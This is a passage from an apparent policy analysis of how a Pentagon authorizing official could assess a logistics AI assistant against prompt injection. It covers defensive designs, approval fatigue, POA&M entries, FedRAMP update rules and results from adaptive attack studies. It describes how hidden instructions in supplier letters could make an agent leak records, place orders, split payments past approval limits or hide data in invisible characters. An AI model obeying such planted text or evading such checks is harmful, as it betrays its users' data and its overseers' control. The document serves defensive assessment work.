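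The fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter enforces the distinction. No tested attack succeeded against it, but it lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average. If the contractor builds the logistics assistant as a search agent plus a mail agent, an assessor should ask how one passes text to the other, because testing each agent separately would miss this attack.

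### Simpler designs and newer ones

Most agencies won't build CaMeL, and many don't need to. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six designs with one principle in common. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Two of the six are the pair of models and the written program that CaMeL combines. The other four are simpler:

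- **Action selector.** The model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. The assistant could offer "order this part" and "show the manual", which is very safe but gives up most of the reason for using a language model.
- **Plan then execute.** The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents. A letter can't add an email, but it can change what a planned email contains.
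- **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each letter and returns something tightly limited, such as yes or no. A hostile letter can then corrupt only the answer about itself.
- **Context minimization.** The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer, which helps against direct injection.

Map-reduce might be enough for a depot that mostly asks which suppliers have a part in stock, but it would be a poor way to diagnose a generator.

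Newer work tries to recover some of the lost usefulness. Nikolaou and colleagues use software to check every path through CaMeL's program before it runs. If a program could place a large order without an approval step, the checker would return that path to the planner so it could write a better program, before the system had spent money or sent any mail.

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, apply labels to agents that run commands on a computer, whose effects are hard to predict. Their software tracks which files and websites a command uses, holds back any changes to files, and then checks the labels. It treats even a request to read a web page as outgoing information, because an attacker can put a secret in the address. They mention OpenAI agents that wrote to a public wiki despite being allowed only to read the web. Labels also stay with saved files, so a hostile letter remains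 untrusted after the assistant saves and reopens it.

### What each control blocks

For the logistics assistant, the measures compare roughly like this:

| Measure | Control | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search letters for commands and known attack phrases | SI-3(8), SI-10 | Copied attacks | The same attack in other words |
| Separate account with approved recipients | AC-6 | Mail to strangers | Records sent to an approved supplier, wrong orders |
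| Labels on letters and records | AC-4, AC-4(1) | Records sent to anyone who may not read them | False statements in answers to mechanics |
| Program written before any letter is read | AC-4, AC-6 | Actions that the mechanic's request didn't call for | A wrong part number, a false recall |
| Supply officer approves outgoing mail | AC-6 | Messages that look wrong | Messages that look right |

The control in the first row is the weakest and the easiest to buy. An authorizing official who could have only two of the five controls should probably choose the separate account and the labels.

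These measures do little to stop a falsified summary. If a supplier's bulletin gives a dangerous torque setting, the assistant can repeat it to the mechanic without violating any information-flow label, because mechanics are supposed to read bulletins. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a milder case. A user asked an agent to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but repeated the planted recommendation when it quoted the reviews.

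The command can reduce this risk by having the assistant show the source of each statement and take torque settings only from the official manuals. An assessor could plant a bulletin with a wrong setting and check which setting the assistant gives the mechanic.

### When people approve too much

The last row of the table depends on a person's attention. Users approve roughly 93 percent of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate, according to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite. The problem is the declining attention rather than the approval rate, since most requests are presumably harmless. A supply officer who reviews 50 drafts a day and receives one hostile draft a year has to spot it among more than 12,000 good ones.

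Reducing approval requests helps if the system still asks about the right things. In tests by Kim and colleagues on office-type work, labels cut the number of approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with a loosely restricted agent, but the share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 percentage points. The tests included only 17 such tasks, so the exact factor may not carry over. If it did, the officer's 50 drafts would fall to about nine, all cases where the system couldn't show that the message was safe.

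But attackers can target any rule that waives approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that split one payment into many small ones. It always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. If the depot waives approval for orders under $500, it also needs a daily limit on their total. Exempting internal mail isn't safe either, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, because an injected message could ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert.

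They also warn that an attacker can hide data in a message using invisible characters, so even a careful officer could approve a leak. Ordinary software should therefore strip those characters and build the approval screen itself, without relying on the model's description of the message. The screen should show the message's recipient, its full text, and any outside letters the assistant read before writing it.

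## How does an authorizing official turn this evidence into a decision?

The logistics command now has a list of controls, some test results, and several weaknesses that it can limit but not remove. An official has to decide from these whether mechanics may use the assistant. Under the Pentagon's procedure, the official authorizes the computers that run the model, and the assessment of the model is part of the evidence.

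### An ATO for the servers, an assessment for the model

DoD's tailoring guide requires an ATO for the infrastructure layer, which goes through the full Risk Management Framework. The model goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, which DoD uses for components below the level of a whole system, and doesn't need its own ATO. Assessors work out which security requirements apply, tailor the controls and test the model.

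The two processes run in parallel. When the contractor finishes fine-tuning, the team adds the model's evidence and a recommended impact rating to the infrastructure's package. An assessor reviews the combined package and sends it to the authorizing official. The procedure is much the same whether the servers are at the depot, in a commercial cloud or inside a vehicle.

Assessing the model separately from the system around it lets several commands reuse evidence about one model, but both assessments can miss prompt injection. The model may do well in tests on its own and the mail server may be configured correctly, yet instructions hidden in a letter can still make the assistant leak records by email. The official should therefore ask testers to attack the finished assistant, with its real permissions and a copy of its document store.

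An ATO covers the people, processes and technology of one system for one mission, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Program managers often assume that a cloud service's provisional authorization, or another program's ATO, covers their system too. The command can reuse the evidence behind such an approval but still needs its own authorization decision.

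### What the official receives

| Step | What any system needs | What the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Categorize | Ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability | A judgment of what its answers could reveal and what a hijacked assistant could order |
| Select controls | The CNSSI 1253 baseline for its ratings | Extra controls, and notes on which ones apply to the model |
| Assess | Scans, interviews and checks of settings | Attacks on the finished assistant |
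| Authorize | Security plan, assessors' report and POA&M | Evidence about the model's origin, training and tests |
| Monitor | Patches, logs and a yearly review of controls | Checks for changed behavior and hostile queries |

According to DoD, the model's share of the package should include:

- where the command got it
- its training background
- scan results
- results of performance and security tests
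- a software bill of materials
- purchase documents and records of changes

The scan results are probably the easiest to overrate, since an ordinary scanner won't find a backdoor in the model's weights. The order of the work also matters, because if a scan finds a serious flaw in the servers, the team has to retest the model after administrators fix the flaw, in case the fix has affected the model.

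DoD advises teams to agree with the official on the evidence needed to move a model from one stage to the next. The official could set the pass marks for the assistant before anyone sees the results. For example, the official could require that the mail server block every message to an unapproved address and that no unfilled order reach a supplier in 600 attempts. A pass wouldn't prove that the next attempt will fail, but a team that agreed to these marks in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

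### Authorize, restrict or refuse

The official can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, or deny it. DoD requires conditions if a team has skipped steps of the framework or lacks adequate evidence. If the contractor can't say where some of the repair records came from, for example, the official could authorize the assistant for six months at one depot, on the condition that the contractor traces those records or retrains the model without them.

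If a scan produces a high or critical finding that the team can't fix before deployment, DoD requires the official to either refuse authorization or use the POA&M to justify going ahead and describe the remaining risks. The POA&M entry only records those risks, so reducing them requires separate measures.

The official could reasonably refuse authorization if the command insisted on unrestricted outgoing mail and testers had shown that a letter could make the assistant disclose unfilled orders. But refusal and delay can also cause harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who blamed software for civilian deaths and said that critical fixes had been waiting for an ATO.

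### A plan with no completion date

Prompt injection makes an awkward POA&M entry, as a comparison with an ordinary flaw shows:

| Field | Outdated library | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The server's software has a published flaw | The model sometimes obeys instructions in letters |
| Fix | Install the corrected version | None known |
| Completion date | 30 January | None that anyone can justify |
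| Proof of completion | A clean scan | None, because a new attack may still work |

DoD's guide isn't much help with risks that can't be fixed. It requires risks left over from tailoring to be "tracked and closed" through the POA&M, but elsewhere acknowledges that some risks "cannot be remediated". A team could enter a date a year away and extend it every year, but the POA&M would then misrepresent a permanent weakness as a delayed repair.

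A more honest approach is to separate the work that the command can finish from the risk that it can't remove. The POA&M for the assistant might contain three entries:

1. By 15 January, the command removes the assistant's permission to send mail outside the depot.
2. By 1 March, the contractor adds labels that keep readiness records out of any message based on a supplier's letter.
3. The official accepts until 1 June that a letter may still cause a false answer or a misleading draft, and then decides again using new test results.

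The third entry has an expiry date instead of a completion date. If the official doesn't renew the acceptance, the assistant stops reading outside letters.

Restrictions on use, data or permissions mostly limit the damage from a hijacking, not its likelihood. If the command removes the assistant's access to the unfilled orders, a hijacked assistant can't send them. It could still give a mechanic a dangerous torque setting, so the official might also require mechanics to check those settings in the manual.

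### What should reopen the decision

DoD says that adding a model to an authorized system typically won't require a new authorization. The authorizing official has the final say, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new decision. DoD also wants new scans whenever a team adds a model, and wants organizations to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into service. The command could put more specific triggers in its monitoring plan:

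| Change | New risk | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Different answers and different resistance to attack | All the attacks and a fixed set of maintenance questions |
| Retraining on new records | More poisoned or sensitive data | Dataset checks, backdoor tests and extraction tests |
| New tool | A hijacked assistant can do more | Permission checks and attacks aimed at that tool |
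| New source of documents | More people can plant instructions | Injection tests using documents of that kind |

If a new model version performs as well as the old one in testing, the command can file the results and keep using the system. A new tool or a new outside source gives attackers more opportunities even if the model hasn't changed, so the official should decide again whether to authorize the system.

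New letters arrive every day from existing suppliers, and the official can't review each one, so monitoring has to cover them. DoD is developing a continuous ATO, which relies on constant monitoring and active defense, but in July 2025 it was still working on the criteria for AI systems.

### FedRAMP and silent updates

A vendor may change its model without asking the command. Many agencies buy cloud services that have been through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which produces security evidence that agencies can reuse. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) allows a provider to add a model to an approved AI service and wait up to 10 business days after finishing to notify customers, provided the change doesn't expose federal data to new services. Mechanics could therefore use a new model for two weeks before the command hears about it.

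If a new AI capability affects federal data in a different way, for example by training on it, the rules are stricter and the provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting. Routine fixes need no notice. FedRAMP's examples include adding a model but don't mention retuning an existing one under the same name, so a provider might plausibly treat retuning as a routine improvement. Providers classify their own changes, but they must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect.

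FedRAMP adopted this approach to get new features to agencies sooner. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers no longer had to ask permission to improve their services, and described the old requirement as one of the main reasons for separate government versions. Agency officials should account for the risk of such changes when they authorize a service, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2025). FedRAMP's approach is in tension with NSPM-11, which calls for government approval before anyone materially modifies AI that the military depends on. The command would need a contract that keeps it on a named version until it has tested the next one.

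The command would have little time for that testing. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases and lists ATOs among the possible "blockers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The command should have its tests ready before a new model comes out.

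The same tests can reveal an update the vendor didn't announce. Integrity checks under SI-7 don't help if the vendor hosts the weights, because the command has no file to check. But software could ask the assistant the same 200 maintenance questions every night and give it some letters containing harmless planted instructions. If the assistant usually answers 190 questions correctly and one night answers only 160, the command should ask the vendor whether the model has changed.

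In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) also began prioritizing conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service needed features such as single sign-on and role-based access, a guarantee that it would keep customers' data separate, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. None of these criteria concerned prompt injection or poisoning, but they determined which services went first and were not the full security review.

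ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the service and OpenAI's developer platform had received a moderate authorization under FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that relies on "Key Security Indicators" and automated validation. The announcement includes no results from attacks on the models. Agencies can examine the supporting evidence through OpenAI, but each agency still makes its own authorization decision.

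### GenAI.mil

At the Pentagon, a FedRAMP authorization alone is enough only for public information, and sensitive data requires additional controls. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for generative AI, shows some of what those controls involve. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

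On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest level for cloud environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. An official can use that level mainly to determine where sensitive data may go. It provides little evidence about whether a model would follow a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter.

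Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the security work. Engineers built the military version of ChatGPT in an environment separate from the commercial one. A former defense official involved in such tests said that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) prepares these environments while NSA looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. Preparation includes tracking each user's security conditions and anticipating what users will ask. Work on the military version began in February. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it launched almost two months later than that.

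Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon also told Nextgov that they don't want to use the portal's models for combat. The depot's official could impose a similar restriction on use, though public reports don't show whether this one is a formal condition of the authorization. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the list of controls, the attacks that testers tried, or how often those attacks succeeded.

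The portal will also need reassessment. Vincent reported that the Pentagon launched ChatGPT with file uploads and custom assistants and said it would add more features over time. In July, the Pentagon was already teaching sailors to build AI agents. Someone has to decide when a new feature, or an agent that a sailor has connected to another database, needs a fresh security review.

### Do assessors know enough about AI?

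There is little public information on how much assessors of these systems know about AI. Carroll argues that assessors rarely combine deep knowledge of the latest commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the Risk Management Framework, and calls the result "compliance theater". Carroll bases this on documents and practitioners' experience, not a survey of assessors' skills. Carroll also searched public and internal government repositories for baseline figures on how long ATOs take and found none.

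Carroll proposes having AI do much of the testing. Once a system meets a short list of critical controls, officials would stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist and instead pay for automated red teams that attack the system throughout its life. Human experts would supervise these teams and check their results. Carroll acknowledges that people may trust the tools too much, and that collecting so many vulnerabilities in one place would create a target for attackers.

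The Army launched Project Gatekeeper, a faster accreditation process for vendors' software, on 23 October 2026 and plans to add frontier AI models to the security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). If the logistics command used a similar service, its monitoring plan would have to name the person who reads the results and can turn off the assistant's mail.

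## Does meeting the controls show that a system is secure when the attacks have no known fix?

Meeting the controls shows that the command has put certain safeguards in place for the logistics assistant. It doesn't show whether those safeguards stop prompt injection, or how much reason there is to believe that they do.

A control can be judged on compliance, effectiveness and assurance. Under SI-10 (Information Input Validation), the command complies if a filter checks every supplier's letter before the assistant reads it. The filter is effective if it stops the instructions hidden in those letters. Assurance is the grounds for believing that it will stop them, including instructions that nobody has written yet. The Risk Management Framework requires more than compliance, since assessors have to check that a control produces the desired result. But when an attack has no known fix, it is much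 harder to show that a filter works than that it is running.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

NIST's volume of assessment procedures, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. For the assistant, they might produce the following:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan and policies | The command chose a safeguard | Whether anyone installed it |
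| Interviews | Staff understand the safeguard and their part in it | Whether it works |
| Settings and logs | The safeguard is running | Whether it stops attacks |
| A fixed set of attack prompts | The assistant resists those prompts | Prompts written for this assistant |
| Attacks by testers who adapt | Those testers failed with the time and tools they had | Attackers with more of either |
| Analysis of the design | A certain action is impossible if stated assumptions hold | Whether the assumptions hold |

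Plans, interviews and settings mostly provide evidence of compliance. An assessor could review them all without learning whether text in a letter can hijack the assistant. Tests and design analysis provide evidence of effectiveness, but how strong it is depends on how hard the testers tried and how sound the analysis is.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to test a defense with a fixed set of prompts. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked twelve published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90 percent against most of the defenses.

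All of its attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, selects the most promising versions, and updates its approach. In some tests, a language model rewrote earlier attempts based on the target's responses. In others, the team trained an attacking model with rewards or used gradients. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

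The table shows some of the results on 80 AgentDojo cases. "Fixed" is the benchmark's standard attack text, and "adaptive" is an automated search that could try up to 800 versions per case.

| Defense | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% |
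| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% |
| PIGuard | A second model screens the text | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini column is the most worrying for an assessor. The fixed test recorded no successful attacks in any row, so it couldn't distinguish a defended model from an undefended one, even though the search succeeded against the undefended model in three cases out of four. The search usually needed fewer than a hundred tries.

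Some of the defenses helped. PIGuard lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini from 100 to 71 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74 to 39 percent.

Human competitors were better attackers than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search broke 69 percent and the competitors together broke all of them. Most individual attempts still failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, only 0.2 or 0.3 percent of submissions succeeded, depending on the model's settings.

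A supplier writing to a depot has a harder job than these attackers, who could watch the agent's response to each attempt. But the supplier could rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant, and practice on that. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defense robust, and can at best show that testers tried as hard as they could to break it and failed.

### Newer models, stronger attackers

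Later work found the same problem, though not always to the same degree. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across several defenses on one small model rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones.

The best models have improved a great deal since then, but how secure they appear depends on who attacks them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. Each attack tried to make the target agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The team used harmless actions because a model may refuse a harmful one when it recognizes the harm, and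 they wanted to know whether it would follow a planted instruction at all.

When three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. When Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) each resisted in only one of the 100 scenarios.

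Google's protections outside the model were off in these tests, so a finished product may resist attacks better. In a smaller test with the protections on, attacks on an older Gemini model succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 attempts.

An assessment can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the assistant. A command that tested Argon with one of the weaker attackers would have recorded a perfect score, but that score would have stopped being accurate as soon as a better attacker became available.

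The defenses that held up best in 2026 don't rely on the model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts against nine setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets that testers had planted. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it prevented any leaks in 15,000 attempts. This result supports the use of SI-15 (Information Output Filtering), though a planted secret is easier to recognize than a depot's shortage of pumps, which the assistant could describe in many ways.

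Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against written rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The team calls this one small data point because they used a weak model and a single handmade attack. That attack was probably weak too, since it succeeded less often than the fixed ones.

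### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers make n attempts, each with the same independent chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For n = 300, that is about 1 percent.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.01 and k = 100, that is 63 percent. So a system can pass a test that sounds thorough even though an attacker who tries repeatedly will probably get in.

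| Attempts without a success | Upper limit per attempt | Upper limit for an attacker with 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To bring the attacker's chance of success below 5 percent, testers generally need about 58 times as many clean attempts as the attacker will make. Software can easily run 5,840 tests, but the calculation rests on assumptions that real tests and attackers don't satisfy.

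The first is that the attempts are independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated, and the same applies to failed attacks. If 300 prompts are really ten ideas with 30 wordings each, and the wordings of each idea either all succeed or all fail, the testers have made only ten independent attempts. The upper limit is then about 26 percent per idea.

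The calculation also assumes that every target is equally easy. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 percent. The figures fit much better if each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance in 63 percent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, which would give success rates of 4.7, 34 and 63 percent. This doesn't prove that the remaining scenarios are safe, but an official should ask for results by scenario, because an average could hide that the depot's mail is the easy target.

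Most importantly, the 1 percent limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as the test, and attackers have no reason to draw from that pool. They learn from each failure, look for the weakest part of the system, and need only one success. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of a coding agent in which 72 scenarios, run ten times each, produced no successful attack. One researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample. More runs of the same 72 scenarios would have lowered the limit without revealing that attack.

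### The case against relying on controls

Critics of authorization make the simpler complaint that it rewards paperwork. According to Carroll, an authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so complete documents become a proxy for good security. A package that looks familiar goes through more easily, whatever the system's condition. Assessments range from a phone call to a physical audit. Some programs also look for an official who asks for less.

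The evidence can also be out of date, because a package describes the system on the day somebody wrote the package and may be wrong by the time officials review it. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll finds that officials usually review a system again only when its authorization expires, after one to three years.

Government audits support part of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed five weapons programs in 2021 and found that three had signed contracts that didn't specify cybersecurity requirements. Contractors told GAO that an instruction to "comply with the RMF" didn't tell them what the government wanted. In 2024, GAO reported complaints from agencies that cloud providers often lacked complete documentation. These findings, which Carroll cites, concern contracts and documents and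 don't measure whether authorized systems are any harder to break into, which would be more useful to know.

AI adds a risk of false confidence to the wasted effort. An official with no background in machine learning might see that a system meets all of SAFE-AI's controls for prompt injection and assume that prompt injection is a solved problem.

Adding more filters won't necessarily help, because an attacker can search for text that gets past all of them at once. Three filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss 0.1 percent if their misses were independent, but such a search can make the real rate higher. Nasr and colleagues did get past combinations of filters. Andrew Lohn of CSET, the Georgetown center that published Carroll's brief, has argued more generally that defense in depth is breaking down against adaptive attackers who use AI.

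NIST has also moved away from one-time approval. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition* announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, though the proof doesn't show that successful prompts are easy to find.

### What controls do when the model fails

Many controls can work well without making a model harder to fool, because they are meant to limit what happens after it is fooled.

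Here is an example with invented numbers. A hostile letter has a 1 percent chance of hijacking the assistant, which can read 5,000 sensitive records and send them out. The expected loss is 50 records per letter. If the supplier releases a model that is ten times harder to hijack, the expected loss falls to 5. If the command instead uses AC-6 (Least Privilege) to restrict the assistant to the 20 records that the current mechanic needs, it falls to 0.2. This restriction also limits the loss from any one hijacking to 20 records, even if the 1 percent estimate is badly wrong.

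Other controls, such as AU-2 (Event Logging), help people notice attacks and respond to them. Because one official has accepted the risk, people can ask that official why the assistant had access to the records at all.

Even Carroll, who harshly criticizes the process, wouldn't abolish it. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, had proposed dropping compliance checks before authorization and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll objects that a fine can't undo the loss of sensitive data or lives.

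Both sides are mostly right, because they judge controls by different standards. A completed set of controls is very weak evidence that the model will resist an attack, but it can be strong evidence that a successful attack will do limited damage, provided the assessors tested those limits rather than only reading about them.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a way of keeping those two kinds of claim apart. It is a structured argument that starts with a specific claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used such arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants. For the assistant, one might begin with the claim that no letter can make it email unfilled orders outside the depot:

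1. The assistant can send messages only through the depot's mail server. The evidence is the network settings and a test of other routes, such as web requests.
2. The server refuses outside addresses for the assistant's account, whatever the message contains. The evidence is the server's rules and a set of test messages.
3. The assistant can't change those rules. The evidence is a list of its permissions and a failed attempt to make a change.

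Testers don't have to fool the model to check any of this. They can log in with the assistant's account and act as if they had hijacked it. The mail server is ordinary software that applies the same rule every time, so sending a few dozen well-chosen messages from that account gives better evidence here than trying to fool the model with thousands of hostile letters.

The claim that the assistant gives correct torque settings even when a supplier's bulletin is false depends on the model, and the only evidence for it is test results, with all the limits described above. An official who reads the two arguments side by side can see which claim is well supported, but couldn't tell from a list of controls marked "satisfied".

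An assurance case can also become mere paperwork. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, in which 14 people died, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it was supposed to identify, partly because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe. The command should assign someone to look for flaws in the argument, such as the possibility that a supply officer will forward the assistant's draft to a supplier without reading it closely.

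### Red teams that keep attacking

Carroll proposes automated red teams that would attack without warning. Each program would fund them with a fixed share of its budget or a separate line in its cost estimate. Continuous testing suits AI better than a yearly review because both the assistant and the attackers change quickly. Automated red-teaming is also advancing. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* (2026) that it trained an attacking model because its existing red-teaming methods didn't scale.

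The command would have to choose carefully which attacker it buys. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Argon looked perfect against a weak attacker, so a cheap red team run every night could produce a year of misleadingly reassuring reports. The contract could require the vendor to show that its attacker can break a system with a known weakness, and to switch to stronger models as they appear.

The command should count distinct weaknesses rather than successful attacks, because counting attacks rewards the red team for repeating itself. It also can't assume that the model's developer can fix whatever the red team finds through training. Zorz reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

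Carroll also proposes that once one military official authorizes a system, the other services should be able to field it while red teams watch for problems. That would be risky for an assistant that reads outside documents. A second depot has different suppliers and records, and perhaps a more permissive mail server, so an attack that was harmless at the first could be serious there.

### Limits outside the model

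The strongest assurance comes from designs that stay safe when the model gives in. CaMeL is one, and Nasr and colleagues left it and similar designs out of their tests because in most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail. Narisetty and colleagues connect these designs to an old idea in computer security, the reference monitor, which is a piece of software that checks every action against a policy. It has to meet three conditions, which an assessor can turn into questions about the depot:

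- **It checks every action.** Can the assistant reach the mail server or the parts database by any route that skips the check?
- **Nobody can tamper with it.** Can the assistant, or anyone who writes to it, edit the rules?
- **It is small enough to verify.** Can one engineer read all of the rules and explain them?

An agency can answer these questions with methods its assessors already know, which is a large practical advantage over measuring a model's resistance to attack.

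There is still little evidence that such designs work. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested them with fixed attacks, the same method that made the twelve broken defenses look effective. The checks also depend on correct labels, and most designs label whatever the user types as trusted. If a mechanic pastes a paragraph from a supplier's letter into a question, the system could treat the hidden instruction in it as the mechanic's own.

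A monitor also cannot catch a false torque setting in an answer. For that risk, the official still has to rely on test results and mechanics who check the manual.

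## Should a security authorization also answer for reliability, robustness and bias?

The logistics assistant can give a wrong torque setting because a supplier planted it in a bulletin or because the model made a mistake. The damage to the generator is the same, but the Pentagon treats the first as a security problem and the second as a performance problem, and makes different people responsible for each. The authorizing official probably shouldn't have to judge how good a model is, but should refuse to authorize one until somebody qualified has tested it against a stated standard.

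### The present division

DoD writes in its tailoring guide that authorizing officials are "not responsible for model performance", but that they should consider performance figures in their risk decisions. DoD sets no performance expectations in the guide, leaving those to its Responsible AI Toolkit and to each military organization's rules for its own uses of AI.

The security package can therefore contain a test score without a pass mark. For example, it might show that the assistant answered 190 of 200 maintenance questions correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on what the ten wrong answers were and how often mechanics check the manual. In July 2025, DoD wrote that its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and AI system owners would probably still have to set minimum performance levels.

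### One error, two possible causes

Suppose the drone classifier starts missing trucks. An enemy may have painted them, which is evasion, or snow may have covered the landscape when the model was trained only on summer images, which is drift. DoD lists bias and drift alongside data poisoning as threats to a deployed model. Integrity is already a security objective, but it concerns unauthorized changes to information, so it doesn't cover drift caused by snow. Until an investigator finds the cause, it may be unclear who is responsible for the failure.

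Fixing a security problem can also make a reliability problem worse. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 enemy vehicles carry paint designed to fool a classifier. The classifier misses half of those and 10 percent of the rest, or 108 in all. Adversarial training halves the misses among painted vehicles but raises the miss rate for the others to 12 percent. The classifier now misses about 123 vehicles, so the security fix has made it worse overall. If the enemy had painted 500 vehicles, the same training would have cut the misses from 300 to 185. Someone has to compare the two kinds of error and estimate how many vehicles the enemy will paint.

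NIST's January 2026 outline brings some of these concerns into the security controls. Under CM-4 (Impact Analyses), NIST lists bias, drift and changed accuracy among the possible effects of a configuration change. Under SA-15(1) (Quality Metrics), it writes that models "are not expected to be deployed" unless they meet the organization's metrics. NIST seems to be thinking mainly of resistance to known attacks, but an agency could easily add ordinary accuracy. The agency would have to choose to apply SA-15(1), though, because no NIST baseline includes it.

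### NIST's other framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is separate from the similarly named Risk Management Framework that leads to an ATO. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, and its use is voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions, which are govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Security and resilience together are one of them, and the others include validity and reliability, safety, and fairness with harmful bias managed.

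The AI RMF would help the command list what could go wrong with the assistant besides an attack. It doesn't set a pass mark or require an official to sign anything. For security, it refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-37, and DoD presents its tailoring guide as a response to that direction.

### Operational testing

Pentagon testers have a more demanding procedure, set out in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). This manual requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. For the drone classifier, precision is the share of reported vehicles that are real, and recall is the share of real vehicles that it reports:

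precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

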